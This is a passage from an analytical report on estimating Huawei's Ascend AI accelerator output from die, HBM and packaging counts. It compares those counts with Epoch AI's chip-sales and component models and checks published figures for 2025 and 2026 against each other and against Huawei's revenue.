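Combining counts helps less for Huawei, because there is no usable packaging count. Logic and memory combine to 1.54, compared with 1.65 for memory alone. Even that improvement assumes that the logic count measures dies used. If Huawei was storing surplus dies, the logic figure is an upper limit on output, not an estimate, and averaging it with the memory figure would pull the answer upwards.

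The formula also gives the same narrow range however far apart the estimates are. If the memory count gave 500,000 and the packaging count 2 million, the range would still be a factor of 1.35, around an average inconsistent with both counts. So the analyst should first check whether the counts are compatible. The error in the ratio of two independent estimates follows the same rule as the error in a product. With the ranges above, the memory and packaging counts can differ by a factor of up to 1.9 and stay within the 90 percent range, and the logic and memory counts by up to 2.7.

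### When the counts share an error

Packaging yield affects all three counts, and Epoch AI includes it in all three of its conversion formulas. If an analyst assumes 80 percent and the actual yield is 70, all three estimates are too high by the same proportion, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

To combine counts with a shared error, the analyst removes that error from each count, combines what is left and then puts the shared error back once. A shared packaging yield error of a factor of 1.13 raises the combined range only from 1.35 to 1.36, because the other errors are much larger. If the shared error were 1.3, the combined range would be 1.43, and more counts with the same error could not bring it below 1.3.

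The effect is stronger in the estimate of Huawei's leftover foreign HBM, a subtraction in which packaging yield appears twice. Treating yield as a simple multiplier would understate the error in that estimate.

The counts can also share sources. SemiAnalysis published the usual estimates of SMIC's capacity, TSMC's dies, the foreign HBM stock and CXMT's HBM wafers, so Huawei's logic and memory counts both depend on one firm's contacts and assumptions. Epoch AI uses several of these figures. 3DTested's figures, a stock of 11.7 million stacks and CXMT output of about 2.2 million stacks in 2026, also come from SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently support the more familiar 13 million and 2 million.

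Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when they may share a source. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 closely matches the number that Huawei expected to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. But half of Epoch's total comes from Huawei's reported shipping plan, so for that half the comparison may only be between two accounts of Huawei's plans. The half based on memory is a better test, but it is too small to confirm the whole figure.

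NIST's guidance includes covariances, which account for related errors, in the combined uncertainty where appropriate. An analyst rarely has the data to calculate them for a case like Huawei's. A rough substitute is to list the source of every input and treat two counts as one if their main inputs share a source.

### Stocks and delays

The counts are hard to match because the parts in an accelerator are made in different months, and some come from inventory that outsiders can't see.

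Forecasts for Huawei in 2025 show that very different die counts can fit the same accelerator output when a company has a stockpile of dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends, which would need about 1.8 million dies at a packaging yield of 80 percent. Huawei would therefore have added more than 600,000 dies to its stockpile, on top of any left from TSMC. But JP Morgan, according to 3DTested, expected Chinese factories to make only 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025. In that case, Huawei would have drawn about 1.2 million dies from its stockpile to ship the same number of accelerators.

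An unseen stockpile of parts matters less over a longer period because a company can use it only once. Parts for 500,000 accelerators would increase one year's output of 1 million by half, but would increase three years' output at that rate by only a sixth.

Delays are hard to compare because publications measure them from different starting points. Tom's Hardware, for example, compares eight months for an Ascend with three for similar TSMC processes. 3DTested breaks the eight months into six for making the chip and two for packaging and assembly. It gives 90 to 100 days for a TSMC wafer, plus 30 to 60 days for CoWoS packaging. The three months therefore probably leave out packaging, and the comparable figure for TSMC is four to five months. For American chips, Epoch AI uses ten weeks between a completed logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator in its methodology, and twelve in its FAQ.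 Neither figure includes the time spent making the wafer.

Using too short a delay matches accelerators with wafers made later than the ones they came from. If production is growing, there are more of these later wafers, so the estimate is too high. The size of the error depends on the growth rate, as the table shows for steady growth through the year.

| Growth over a year | Example | Delay wrong by one month | By three months | By five months |
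|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, according to Patel and colleagues | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 times | Output that doubles yearly | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| 6 times | CXMT's HBM wafers in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis | 16% | 57% | 111% |

The last column shows how much the estimate changes between a delay of three months and one of eight. For SMIC's wafers, the error is tolerable compared with the uncertainty about share and yield. For CXMT's memory, it could more than double the estimate, so an analyst needs to know the delay much more precisely for memory than for logic.

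The streams also have different delays. An Ascend finished at the end of December would need a logic wafer that SMIC started around the end of April, memory wafers that CXMT started around the end of July (at Epoch AI's five-month delay) and a place on a packaging line from about the end of October. The logic, memory and packaging figures for the same quarter would therefore not match even if every figure were exact. Annual totals suffer less from this, and Epoch AI trusts its annual estimates more than its quarterly ones.

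### Which accelerators did the parts go into?

Even exact counts wouldn't always reveal how many of each model a company made. Let a, b and c be the numbers of 910Cs, 950DTs and 950PRs that Huawei starts to package, and assume that the 950PR has no HBM. The parts used are then:

**Logic dies = 2a + 2b + 2c**

**HBM stacks = 8a + 4b**

**Packages = a + b + c**

All three models have two dies each, so the number of dies is always twice the number of packages. The logic count can therefore confirm the packaging count but can't distinguish the models. That leaves two useful equations for three unknowns, and many mixes fit both. For example, two 950DTs use the same parts as one 910C and one 950PR: four dies, eight stacks and two packages. Huawei could swap any number of these pairs for each other without changing any of the three totals.

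The first row of the table is Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, and the other two mixes would use the same parts:

| 910C | 950DT | 950PR | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430,000 | 320,000 | 750,000 | 880,000 |
| 590,000 | 0 | 910,000 | 930,000 |
| 0 | 1,180,000 | 320,000 | 750,000 |

The total is 1.5 million accelerators in every row, but their computing power varies by almost a quarter. Counting memory by type, as Epoch AI does, reduces the ambiguity. The older 16 GB stacks suit the 910C but not the 950DT, so the number of older stacks determines a and the number of newer ones determines b.

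The 950PRs are whatever remains, so their number is much less certain than the total. Suppose a packaging count gives 1.5 million accelerators, accurate to within a factor of 1.5, and memory supply accounts for exactly 750,000 of them. The total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.25 million, so the number of 950PRs could be anywhere from 250,000 to 1.5 million. Errors in the memory count would widen that range.

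A logic wafer yields enough dies for about seven 910Cs or 24 Ascend 950s, so a wafer count could in principle help distinguish 910Cs from 950s. But a count that is uncertain by a factor of 2.4 can't do so, and it would miss any 910Cs built with TSMC dies. No logic count could distinguish the 950PR from the 950DT, because they use the same compute die.

The split between 910Bs and 910Cs can double or halve the number of accelerators that Huawei gets from TSMC's dies, but total computing power should be roughly the same either way because the number of compute dies doesn't change. An estimate in H100-equivalents is therefore safer than a number of units when an analyst doesn't know the split.

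### What a mismatch can mean

Sometimes two counts differ by more than their errors can explain. The direction of the difference then narrows the possible causes.

| What the analyst finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Many more logic dies than the memory or packages can account for | Huawei is storing dies; the true die yield is lower; SMIC gives Ascend a smaller share of wafers |
| More memory than the packages can account for | Huawei is storing HBM; other chip designers are buying it; the memory yield is lower |
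| More packages than the memory can account for | Some accelerators have no HBM; there is a hidden supply of HBM; other companies' chips are using the packaging line |

The 950PR shows why an unknown product belongs on the list. An analyst who had seen the packages but assumed eight stacks per package would have inferred a large supply of smuggled HBM that didn't exist.

For American chips, Epoch AI calculates the difference by taking the world's supply of components and subtracting what the four main designers used. It found that 36 percent of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, had gone elsewhere, and it links this to Chinese stockpiling before the export controls. Samsung's 7 million stacks in December would have been worth $1.3–1.7 billion, about half or more of the difference.

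The size of the unexplained share is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share was almost as large before the December rush. Epoch estimates that the four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of the supply throughout 2024. The drop to 15 percent in the first quarter of 2025, just after the controls took effect, is stronger evidence. Epoch warns that the unexplained share also includes untracked customers, unsold inventory and errors in its estimates.

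Comparing counts can also fail to reveal a large hidden supply. Suppose that known sources provide enough memory for 800,000 accelerators, and that Huawei secretly obtains enough for another 200,000. A perfect packaging count would find 1 million, which is 1.25 times the memory count. With the illustrative ranges of 1.5 for packaging and 1.65 for memory, the two counts are compatible up to a ratio of 1.9, so this difference would not stand out. The secret supply would have to be about nine tenths as large as the known one to be noticeable. If Huawei also packaged the extra accelerators on a secret line, using stored dies, the packaging count would leave them out too and the counts would agree.

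The 950DT could soon provide an example of a mismatch. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and the old stock of foreign HBM doesn't suit the chip. If Huawei ships the 950DT in large numbers while that remains true, the main explanations would be that CXMT or another Chinese company is making more HBM than reporters have learned, or that newer foreign HBM is still reaching Huawei. A teardown that identified the maker of the DRAM dies could distinguish between them.

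## How well does the method work where more is known?

Outsiders cannot check an estimate of Ascend output against the true number. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are easier to study, because outsiders can also count their accelerators using company accounts, and executives have occasionally announced totals. Epoch AI has built two linked models of these companies. Chip Sales estimates how many accelerators each one sold, and Chip Components converts those sales into the parts used and compares them with supply. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's component data still covered only 2024 and 2025, although it had updated its sales files that month.

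### From revenue to parts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses management's remarks to investors to split that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, then divides each portion by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated sales of 541,000 B300s at about $43,000 each. Nvidia doesn't publish average prices, so the price estimates are a weak point. Epoch's range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300 changes the estimated count by about 14 percent either way.

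Estimating output takes more steps for Google's accelerators, called TPUs. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles part of the design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion of it to TPUs. To get a price, Epoch estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The newest model, the v7, costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60 percent gross margin Google would pay $12,500. Another research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean about 50 percent more chips for the same money.

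For Amazon's accelerators, called Trainium, Epoch relies mainly on a total that the company announced.

Revenue doesn't include accelerators that a company made but didn't sell. Epoch AI therefore adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China and could no longer export there after April 2025. It also adds the 700,000 H200s Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025. Together, these unsold chips equal more than a third of the number of accelerators Nvidia sold in the first ten months of that year. Epoch also uses Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to estimate how many unfinished chips and how much memory the two companies had in stock.

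After converting the accelerators into parts, Epoch estimates the supply of each part. For HBM, it starts from Micron's statements that the world market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It estimates the market in each quarter by dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share. For example, if a company has $2 billion of HBM revenue and a fifth of the market, the whole market is $10 billion.

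### Which supplies were nearly used up?

The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025. Packaging then became easier to get and memory scarcer, and the designers' share of the world's HBM, by value, reached 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth. The timing fits what suppliers said. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron both said they had sold all their HBM for the year.

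The four designers used only about a tenth of the world's 3 to 5 nm logic wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. The rest went to companies that made phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, whereas more packaging or HBM required new capacity.

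The table shows what these results would have meant for an analyst who knew only the total supply, the mix of models and the parts in each, and who used the total supply as an upper limit on output.

| Stream, 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Limit compared with their actual output | Share used by Nvidia | Limit compared with Nvidia's actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 1.15 times | 58.5% | 1.7 times |
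| HBM, by value | 90% | 1.1 times | 69% | 1.4 times |
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 10% | 10 times | 7.4% | 14 times |

A limit based on CoWoS would have been only 1 or 2 percent too high around the start of 2025, but 19 percent too high by the end of the year, compared with 3 percent for HBM. The logic limit would have been useless throughout. Taking the smaller of the CoWoS and HBM limits each quarter would have given a closer estimate than using either one for the whole period.

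The limits are much looser for a single company. Estimating Nvidia's output would have required its share of the packaging lines, just as estimating Ascend output requires Huawei's share of SMIC's wafers. The limits also depend on the mix of models. If HBM cost $15 per GB, the $35 billion market of 2025 would have provided enough memory for 8 million B300s or 29 million H100s.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share slightly higher, at more than 90 percent for CoWoS and about 12 percent for logic. Most of the difference comes from which months of supply Epoch counts. For the higher figures, Epoch assumes that the factory makes the logic wafer 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, compared with 10 weeks in its main methodology. It therefore counts supply from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC was making fewer wafers, and gets 3.2 to 3.5 million instead of 3.8 million.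 The designers use about 400,000 wafers in both versions, which is 12 percent of the smaller supply and 10 percent of the larger. The CoWoS shares differ for the same reason, since about 560,000 wafers is 93 percent of one capacity estimate and 87 percent of the other.

### Comparisons with other analysts

Epoch checks its wafer count against SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025. Epoch's figures are higher in every quarter, by 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent. Epoch suspects the cause is its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, because a higher true price would mean fewer wafers for the same revenue. SemiAnalysis's counts imply an average price of about $21,600, near the top of Epoch's range. Using that price would lower Epoch's total for 3 to 5 nm wafers by only about 3 percent, so the four designers' share of logic would barely change.

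Nvidia's H20 loss provides a check on a different part of the model, the manufacturing cost per chip. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory after the export restrictions, and accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make. Dividing the loss by Epoch's estimate of the manufacturing cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported. The match supports a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per H20. Epoch uses similar cost estimates to convert the rest of Nvidia's inventory into chips, so the check is relevant to that step, but it provides little evidence about prices or the number of chips sold.

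For the other components, Epoch compares its results with figures from banks and market researchers:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
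| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon's share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

The estimates agree closely for Nvidia and less well for the smaller designers. JP Morgan's figures for Google cover all of Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, so they may include chips for other customers such as Meta.

These comparisons are less independent than they look. Epoch takes its CoWoS capacity figures from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki, then cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares and TrendForce's estimates of HBM shares as support. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so it may rely on some of the same industry contacts.

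### Comparisons with the companies' own totals

Company announcements are a harder test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper accelerators (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million accelerators. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

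Epoch's combined count is within 3 percent of Nvidia's, partly because the two errors offset each other. They offset less in computing power because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times as much as an H100. Epoch's total is about 7 percent too low in H100-equivalents.

The Hopper figure is also not an independent test, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's announced total to adjust its model. In January 2026, Epoch corrected an error that had made some of its prices too high. The correction raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's total, so Epoch raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down.

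The largest known error concerns Amazon's Trainium2. Before Amazon announced a total, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimated that it had deployed 2 to 3 million of the chips, with a central figure of 2.5 million. They started from about 1.3 million chips at two large data centres and assumed that these were roughly half of the total. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", which made Epoch's central estimate about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

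An earlier estimate based on packaging came much closer. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of CoWoS wafers to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. You and colleagues dismissed this as too low, but Epoch's revised quarterly figures for 2025 total about 1.1 million. Morgan Stanley made its forecast before most of the chips were produced, so some of its success may be luck. Still, this is the best direct evidence that counting packaging wafers can be more accurate than estimating from finished data centres.

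Epoch's own component model would probably not have exposed the overcount in its January 2026 data, which showed Amazon receiving 2 million Trainium2s in 2025. Subtracting the other three designers' use leaves Amazon with about 7 percent of that year's CoWoS capacity. Counting 2 million Trainium2s would have raised the four designers' combined use from 87 to about 93 percent, which is possible. In the first quarter of 2025, when the lines were already full, the extra chips would have pushed estimated use above 100 percent. But small timing errors could have done the same, so an analyst might reasonably have ignored the excess.

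### How wide are the ranges?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The width varies a lot between chip models, as in the estimates for the third quarter of 2025 in Epoch's January 2026 data.

| Accelerator | Estimated units | 90% range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.2 |
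| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 1.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 | 2.1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none given | none given |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 | 1.2 |

Epoch's ranges are wide for chips that sell in small numbers, because those chips' share of a company's revenue is hard to estimate. Its range for Huawei's Ascend 910C is as narrow as its range for the B300, although it has no revenue figures for Ascends. Epoch calls its Huawei ranges "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them literally.

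Nvidia's announcement suggests that even the better ranges are too narrow. The tops of Epoch's ranges for every Blackwell model in every quarter add up to 2.97 million, just under the 3 million Nvidia announced. Amazon's total also fell well below the range of 2 to 3 million for Trainium2. Three announced totals are too few to measure how often the true figure falls outside the range, but only the Hopper total fell well inside, and Epoch had adjusted its prices to fit that total.

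In the version of the component estimates that gives 12 percent for logic, Epoch draws every uncertain input independently. The range would therefore be too narrow if the same mistake, such as an overestimated packaging yield, affected several chips.

Comparing use with supply still catches some impossible results. For 2025 as a whole, about 5 percent of Epoch AI's 10,000 draws have the four designers using more HBM than existed, and almost none exceed the CoWoS supply. An analyst could discard these draws, which would slightly lower the top of the range. Epoch already does something similar to separate H100s from H200s, which Nvidia reports together. It simulates many possible transitions from one model to the other and gives more weight to those that fit six pieces of public evidence, such as Huang's total and the reported H200 stock.

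Two quarters show why Epoch trusts its yearly totals more than its quarterly ones. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated CoWoS use was 99 percent of supply. Because the two were almost equal, use exceeds supply in a meaningful share of the draws, so the estimate shows only that the lines were about full. The HBM result for the last quarter of 2025 depends on how much Nvidia had in storage. Epoch assumes that half of Nvidia's AI-related raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia bought 70 percent of that HBM in the final quarter. On those assumptions, the stored memory accounts for about $1 billion, or 9 percent of the quarter's world supply. Nvidia's accounts also close in late January, so some of the inventory that Epoch assigns to 2025 belongs to 2026.

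### What carries over to Huawei?

The American case supports estimating an upper limit on Huawei's output from its HBM supply when memory is scarce. In the second half of 2025, the limit calculated from HBM was within 10 percent of what the four designers used. But analysts knew that HBM was scarce partly because SK Hynix and Micron said so, and analysts could measure the supply from those companies' revenue. China's CXMT doesn't report HBM revenue, and no company's accounts list smuggled stacks as HBM.

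The packaging limit depended on three favourable conditions. Published estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 were within about 7 percent of their midpoint, packaging yields were high for most chips, and four companies bought nearly all the capacity. None of these conditions is known to hold for Huawei's packagers.

Counting logic dies worked poorly even with TSMC's detailed revenue data, because AI chips used so little of the supply. Huawei's accelerators may take a larger share of SMIC's 7 nm wafers, so the wafer supply would limit their output more tightly. But without revenue by process, analysts have to rely on capacity estimates such as those of Patel and colleagues. Yield is also uncertain. Epoch assumes that 50 to 85 percent of advanced dies from TSMC work, a factor of about 1.3 either way. The 910C's reported yields are harder to use because it is unclear whether they count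 binned dies.

Huawei also has no independent sales figure like the one used in the American comparison. Epoch combines other analysts' estimates of Ascend shipments, giving the most weight to SemiAnalysis's for the 910C. The usual figures for Huawei's parts also come from SemiAnalysis, so converting those shipments into parts would mostly test whether SemiAnalysis's figures are consistent with each other.

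A single disclosure makes it much easier to estimate the output of Cambricon, a Chinese designer that, like Huawei, depends on SMIC. Cambricon's annual report says that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch uses revenue and an estimated price to calculate that about 7,000 of these were small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI accelerator. The subtraction is rough, but sales of the Siyuan 590 can't have exceeded the reported total. Huawei publishes no equivalent number for its Ascends.

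## Do the published estimates of Huawei's output fit together?

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes, so the available totals come from analysts, officials and unnamed people who know its plans. Their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 812,000, and their forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.5 million. Some of these figures conflict, and others only seem to agree because one source counts dies and another counts packages.

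The lowest figure for 2025 comes from US officials. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates US competition with China, repeated it in a 2026 report. The highest comes from the market research firm IDC, whose data Reuters reviewed for Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (Gulf News, 2025) describes Huawei's plans for 2026, citing Bloomberg's sources. *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (World Journal, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a *Wall Street Journal* article, gives the newspaper's later figure. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) gives IDC's count for the first half of the year.

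| Source | Period | Estimate | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's report | 2025 | At most 200,000 | "Advanced AI chips" | Not explained |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2025 | Up to 1 million, including those in 300,000 910Cs | Dies | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | Packages | Supply-chain model |
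| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | Packages | Mainly other analysts' estimates |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times, April 2026 | 2025 | 812,000 | Accelerators shipped in China | Shipment data |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910C packages | Forecast of Chinese HBM |
| The Substrate newsletter | 2026 | 590,000 | 910C packages | Forecast |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million, including those in 600,000 910Cs | Dies | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
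| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | Packages | Memory supply plus a reported shipping plan |
| *Wall Street Journal*, in World Journal, July 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | Packages | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| IDC, in Baptista and Pan, October 2026 | First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Accelerators shipped in China | Shipment data |

### The 200,000 limit for 2025

The limit of 200,000 can't be a total for all Ascends, because Huawei had already shipped more than 300,000 accelerators by the end of June 2025, according to IDC. It doesn't fit Huawei's revenue either. Tom's Hardware puts the company's AI chip revenue for 2025 at $7.5 billion, which would be $37,500 per chip if Huawei sold 200,000. That is close to the price of Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000 and has about three times the computing power of a 910C.

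The officials' limit of 200,000 may have covered only what Huawei could make without its stock of TSMC dies. That would be a reasonable estimate, since JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025, enough for about 250,000 910Cs after packaging losses. The limit also matches a number reported by Gulf News, which said Huawei told customers that it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, in addition to about 100,000 that it had reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

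Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 make it hard to believe the committee's further claim that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. Even if all 572,000 accelerators were single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have needed about 715,000 good dies at a packaging yield of 80 percent. The accelerators that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would have left at most 440,000 of TSMC's 2.9 million dies. SMIC must therefore have made at least 275,000 dies, or about a million if every accelerator had two.

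### How many 910Cs did Huawei make in 2025?

The other three totals for 2025 are within 2 percent of one another, but they aren't three independent measurements. Epoch AI relies heavily on SemiAnalysis for its 910C figure, and Patel and colleagues made their estimate with almost four months of the year left. IDC's count is stronger evidence because it covers the finished year and comes from a different firm. The Reuters reports don't explain how IDC collected its data or which Ascend models it included. If it also counted smaller chips, the number of 910Bs and 910Cs would be lower than its total.

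The estimates agree much less about which accelerators Huawei made. Bloomberg's sources expected about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' 653,000. Those 300,000 would use 600,000 of the 1 million dies that Bloomberg's sources expected. The other 400,000 dies would be enough for 400,000 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 accelerators. Patel and colleagues' total is 15 percent higher, but it contains 1.46 million dies, almost 50 percent more.

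A reliable price for the 910C would help decide between them. If a 910C sells for twice as much as a 910B, because it has twice the dies and memory, revenue of $7.5 billion implies about $10,300 per 910C on Patel and colleagues' mix and $15,000 on Bloomberg's. If Huawei also kept 100,000 910Cs that brought in no revenue, those prices rise to about $12,000 and $19,000.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Bloomberg's sources expected 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and 600,000 in 2026, or 900,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates 610,000 in 2025 and 430,000 in 2026, or about 1.04 million in total. Huawei could use its stock of foreign HBM in either year, so making fewer chips in 2025 would leave more memory for 2026.

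The memory arithmetic supports this explanation. On Bloomberg's figures, Huawei would have used about 5 million stacks in 2025, including those lost in packaging. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 10.4 million from the stock. Even without smuggled memory, the remaining 5.4 million would be enough for 540,000 more 910Cs, close to the 600,000 that Huawei planned for 2026. Bloomberg's two figures are therefore consistent with each other, and so are Epoch's. But producing both Epoch's 610,000 in 2025 and Bloomberg's 600,000 in 2026 would take more foreign memory than is available in either account.

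Huawei's own statements give only a minimum for its output. In September 2026 the company said that it had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems with hundreds of chips each, according to Mint's *Huawei's Plan to Become China's Nvidia*. If each system had 384 accelerators, they contained at least 384,000 910Cs. Even Bloomberg's plan, the slower schedule, is consistent with that minimum, since it would have produced about 750,000 by then.

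### 1.6 million dies and 1.5 million accelerators

Bloomberg's 1.6 million for 2026 is a number of dies, so it doesn't confirm the forecast of 1.5 million accelerators from Epoch AI and the *Wall Street Journal*. It consists of two dies in each of 600,000 910Cs and four in each of 100,000 units of a later chip, so the plan was for 700,000 accelerators. Epoch's 1.5 million accelerators contain 3 million dies, nearly twice as many, and Huawei would need 3.75 million good dies to finish them at a packaging yield of 80 percent.

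The 950PR explains nearly all of the gap. Without its 750,000 950PRs, Epoch's forecast falls to 750,000 accelerators, close to Bloomberg's 700,000. Bloomberg's sources divided the 1.6 million dies between the 910C and its four-die successor, so their total left out the 950PR. Gulf News connects that successor with the 950DT, but the 950DT that Huawei went on to make has only two dies. The 400,000 dies intended for 100,000 four-die packages would be enough for 200,000 950DTs, before packaging losses.

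Making twice as many dies needn't take twice as many wafers. The defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example implies about 14 good dies per wafer at the 910C's size and 48 at the 950's. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would take 114,000 wafers if they were all the size of the 910C's. Epoch's mix of 860,000 large dies and 2.14 million small ones would take 106,000. The smaller die could therefore account for Epoch's larger forecast without any increase in wafers, although the 950's newer process may have more defects than this example assumes. World Journal puts China's advanced output in 2025 at about 30,000 wafers a month, so either number of dies would take a little under a third of a year's wafers at that rate.

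Two of Patel and colleagues' figures for 2025 also seem to conflict. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but wrote that Huawei would make only 1.175 million Ascends even with memory for every die. The figures fit if the first leaves out packaging losses and about 80 percent of chips survive packaging, because 80 percent of almost 1.5 million is just under 1.2 million.

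### Did the foreign memory run out?

Patel and colleagues' figures don't quite support their prediction that China would exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. If every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 was a 910B, its 2024 and 2025 shipments contain 7.9 million HBM stacks. Making them at a packaging yield of 80 percent would have used 9.8 million stacks. That leaves 3.2 million of the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought, enough for 320,000 more 910Cs.

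Several things could explain the difference. The stock would have run out if a quarter of it had gone to other Chinese designers, and the fifth that Epoch assumes would account for most of the gap. A packaging yield of about 60 percent would also have used up the stock, but that is well below the 75 percent reported in early 2025. A different mix of models in 2024 wouldn't be enough, because about 2 million stacks would remain even if nearly half of that year's accelerators were 910Cs.

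The 3.2 million leftover foreign stacks also undermine the forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Together with the 2 million Chinese stacks, they would have given Huawei more than twice as much memory as Patel and colleagues expected.

### Does Huawei's revenue fit?

Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. CNA's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says the figure is based on orders Huawei had received by the start of May, mostly for the 950PR. Dividing this revenue by each estimate of output gives an average price.

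| Year | Estimate | Accelerators | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US officials | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| 2025 | IDC | 812,000 | $9,200 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | $40,000–48,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | 700,000 | $17,100 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, without the 950DT | 1.18 million | $10,200 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI and the *Wall Street Journal* | 1.5 million | $8,000 |

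The average accelerator in 2026 is a weaker product, because the 950PR has less computing power than the 910C and probably no HBM. This can explain why the average falls from $9,200 to $8,000 in a year of shortage, when, according to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR's price reportedly rose by about 20 percent. The averages for the two years are close per unit of computing power. Patel and colleagues' mix for 2025 comes to about 580,000 H100-equivalents, or $12,900 each, and Epoch's 880,000 for 2026 comes to $13,600 each.

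The prices of individual models are harder to reconcile with the $12 billion. Epoch finds no authoritative price for the 950DT but considers $20,000 reasonable, which would make 320,000 of them worth $6.4 billion. If most of the $12 billion is for 950PRs, the 750,000 950PRs would account for more than $6 billion, or more than $8,000 each. The two models together would then exceed $12 billion even without any 910C sales.

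The most likely explanation is that the expected $12 billion in revenue includes few 950DTs, which Huawei didn't plan to launch until the fourth quarter. Without them, prices of about $8,500 for a 950PR and $13,000 for a 910C would produce that revenue. That 910C price falls between the $10,300 and $15,000 implied by the two accounts of 2025. Selling all 320,000 950DTs as well would raise the year's revenue to about $18 billion, so actual revenue near $12 billion would suggest that Huawei sold few of them.

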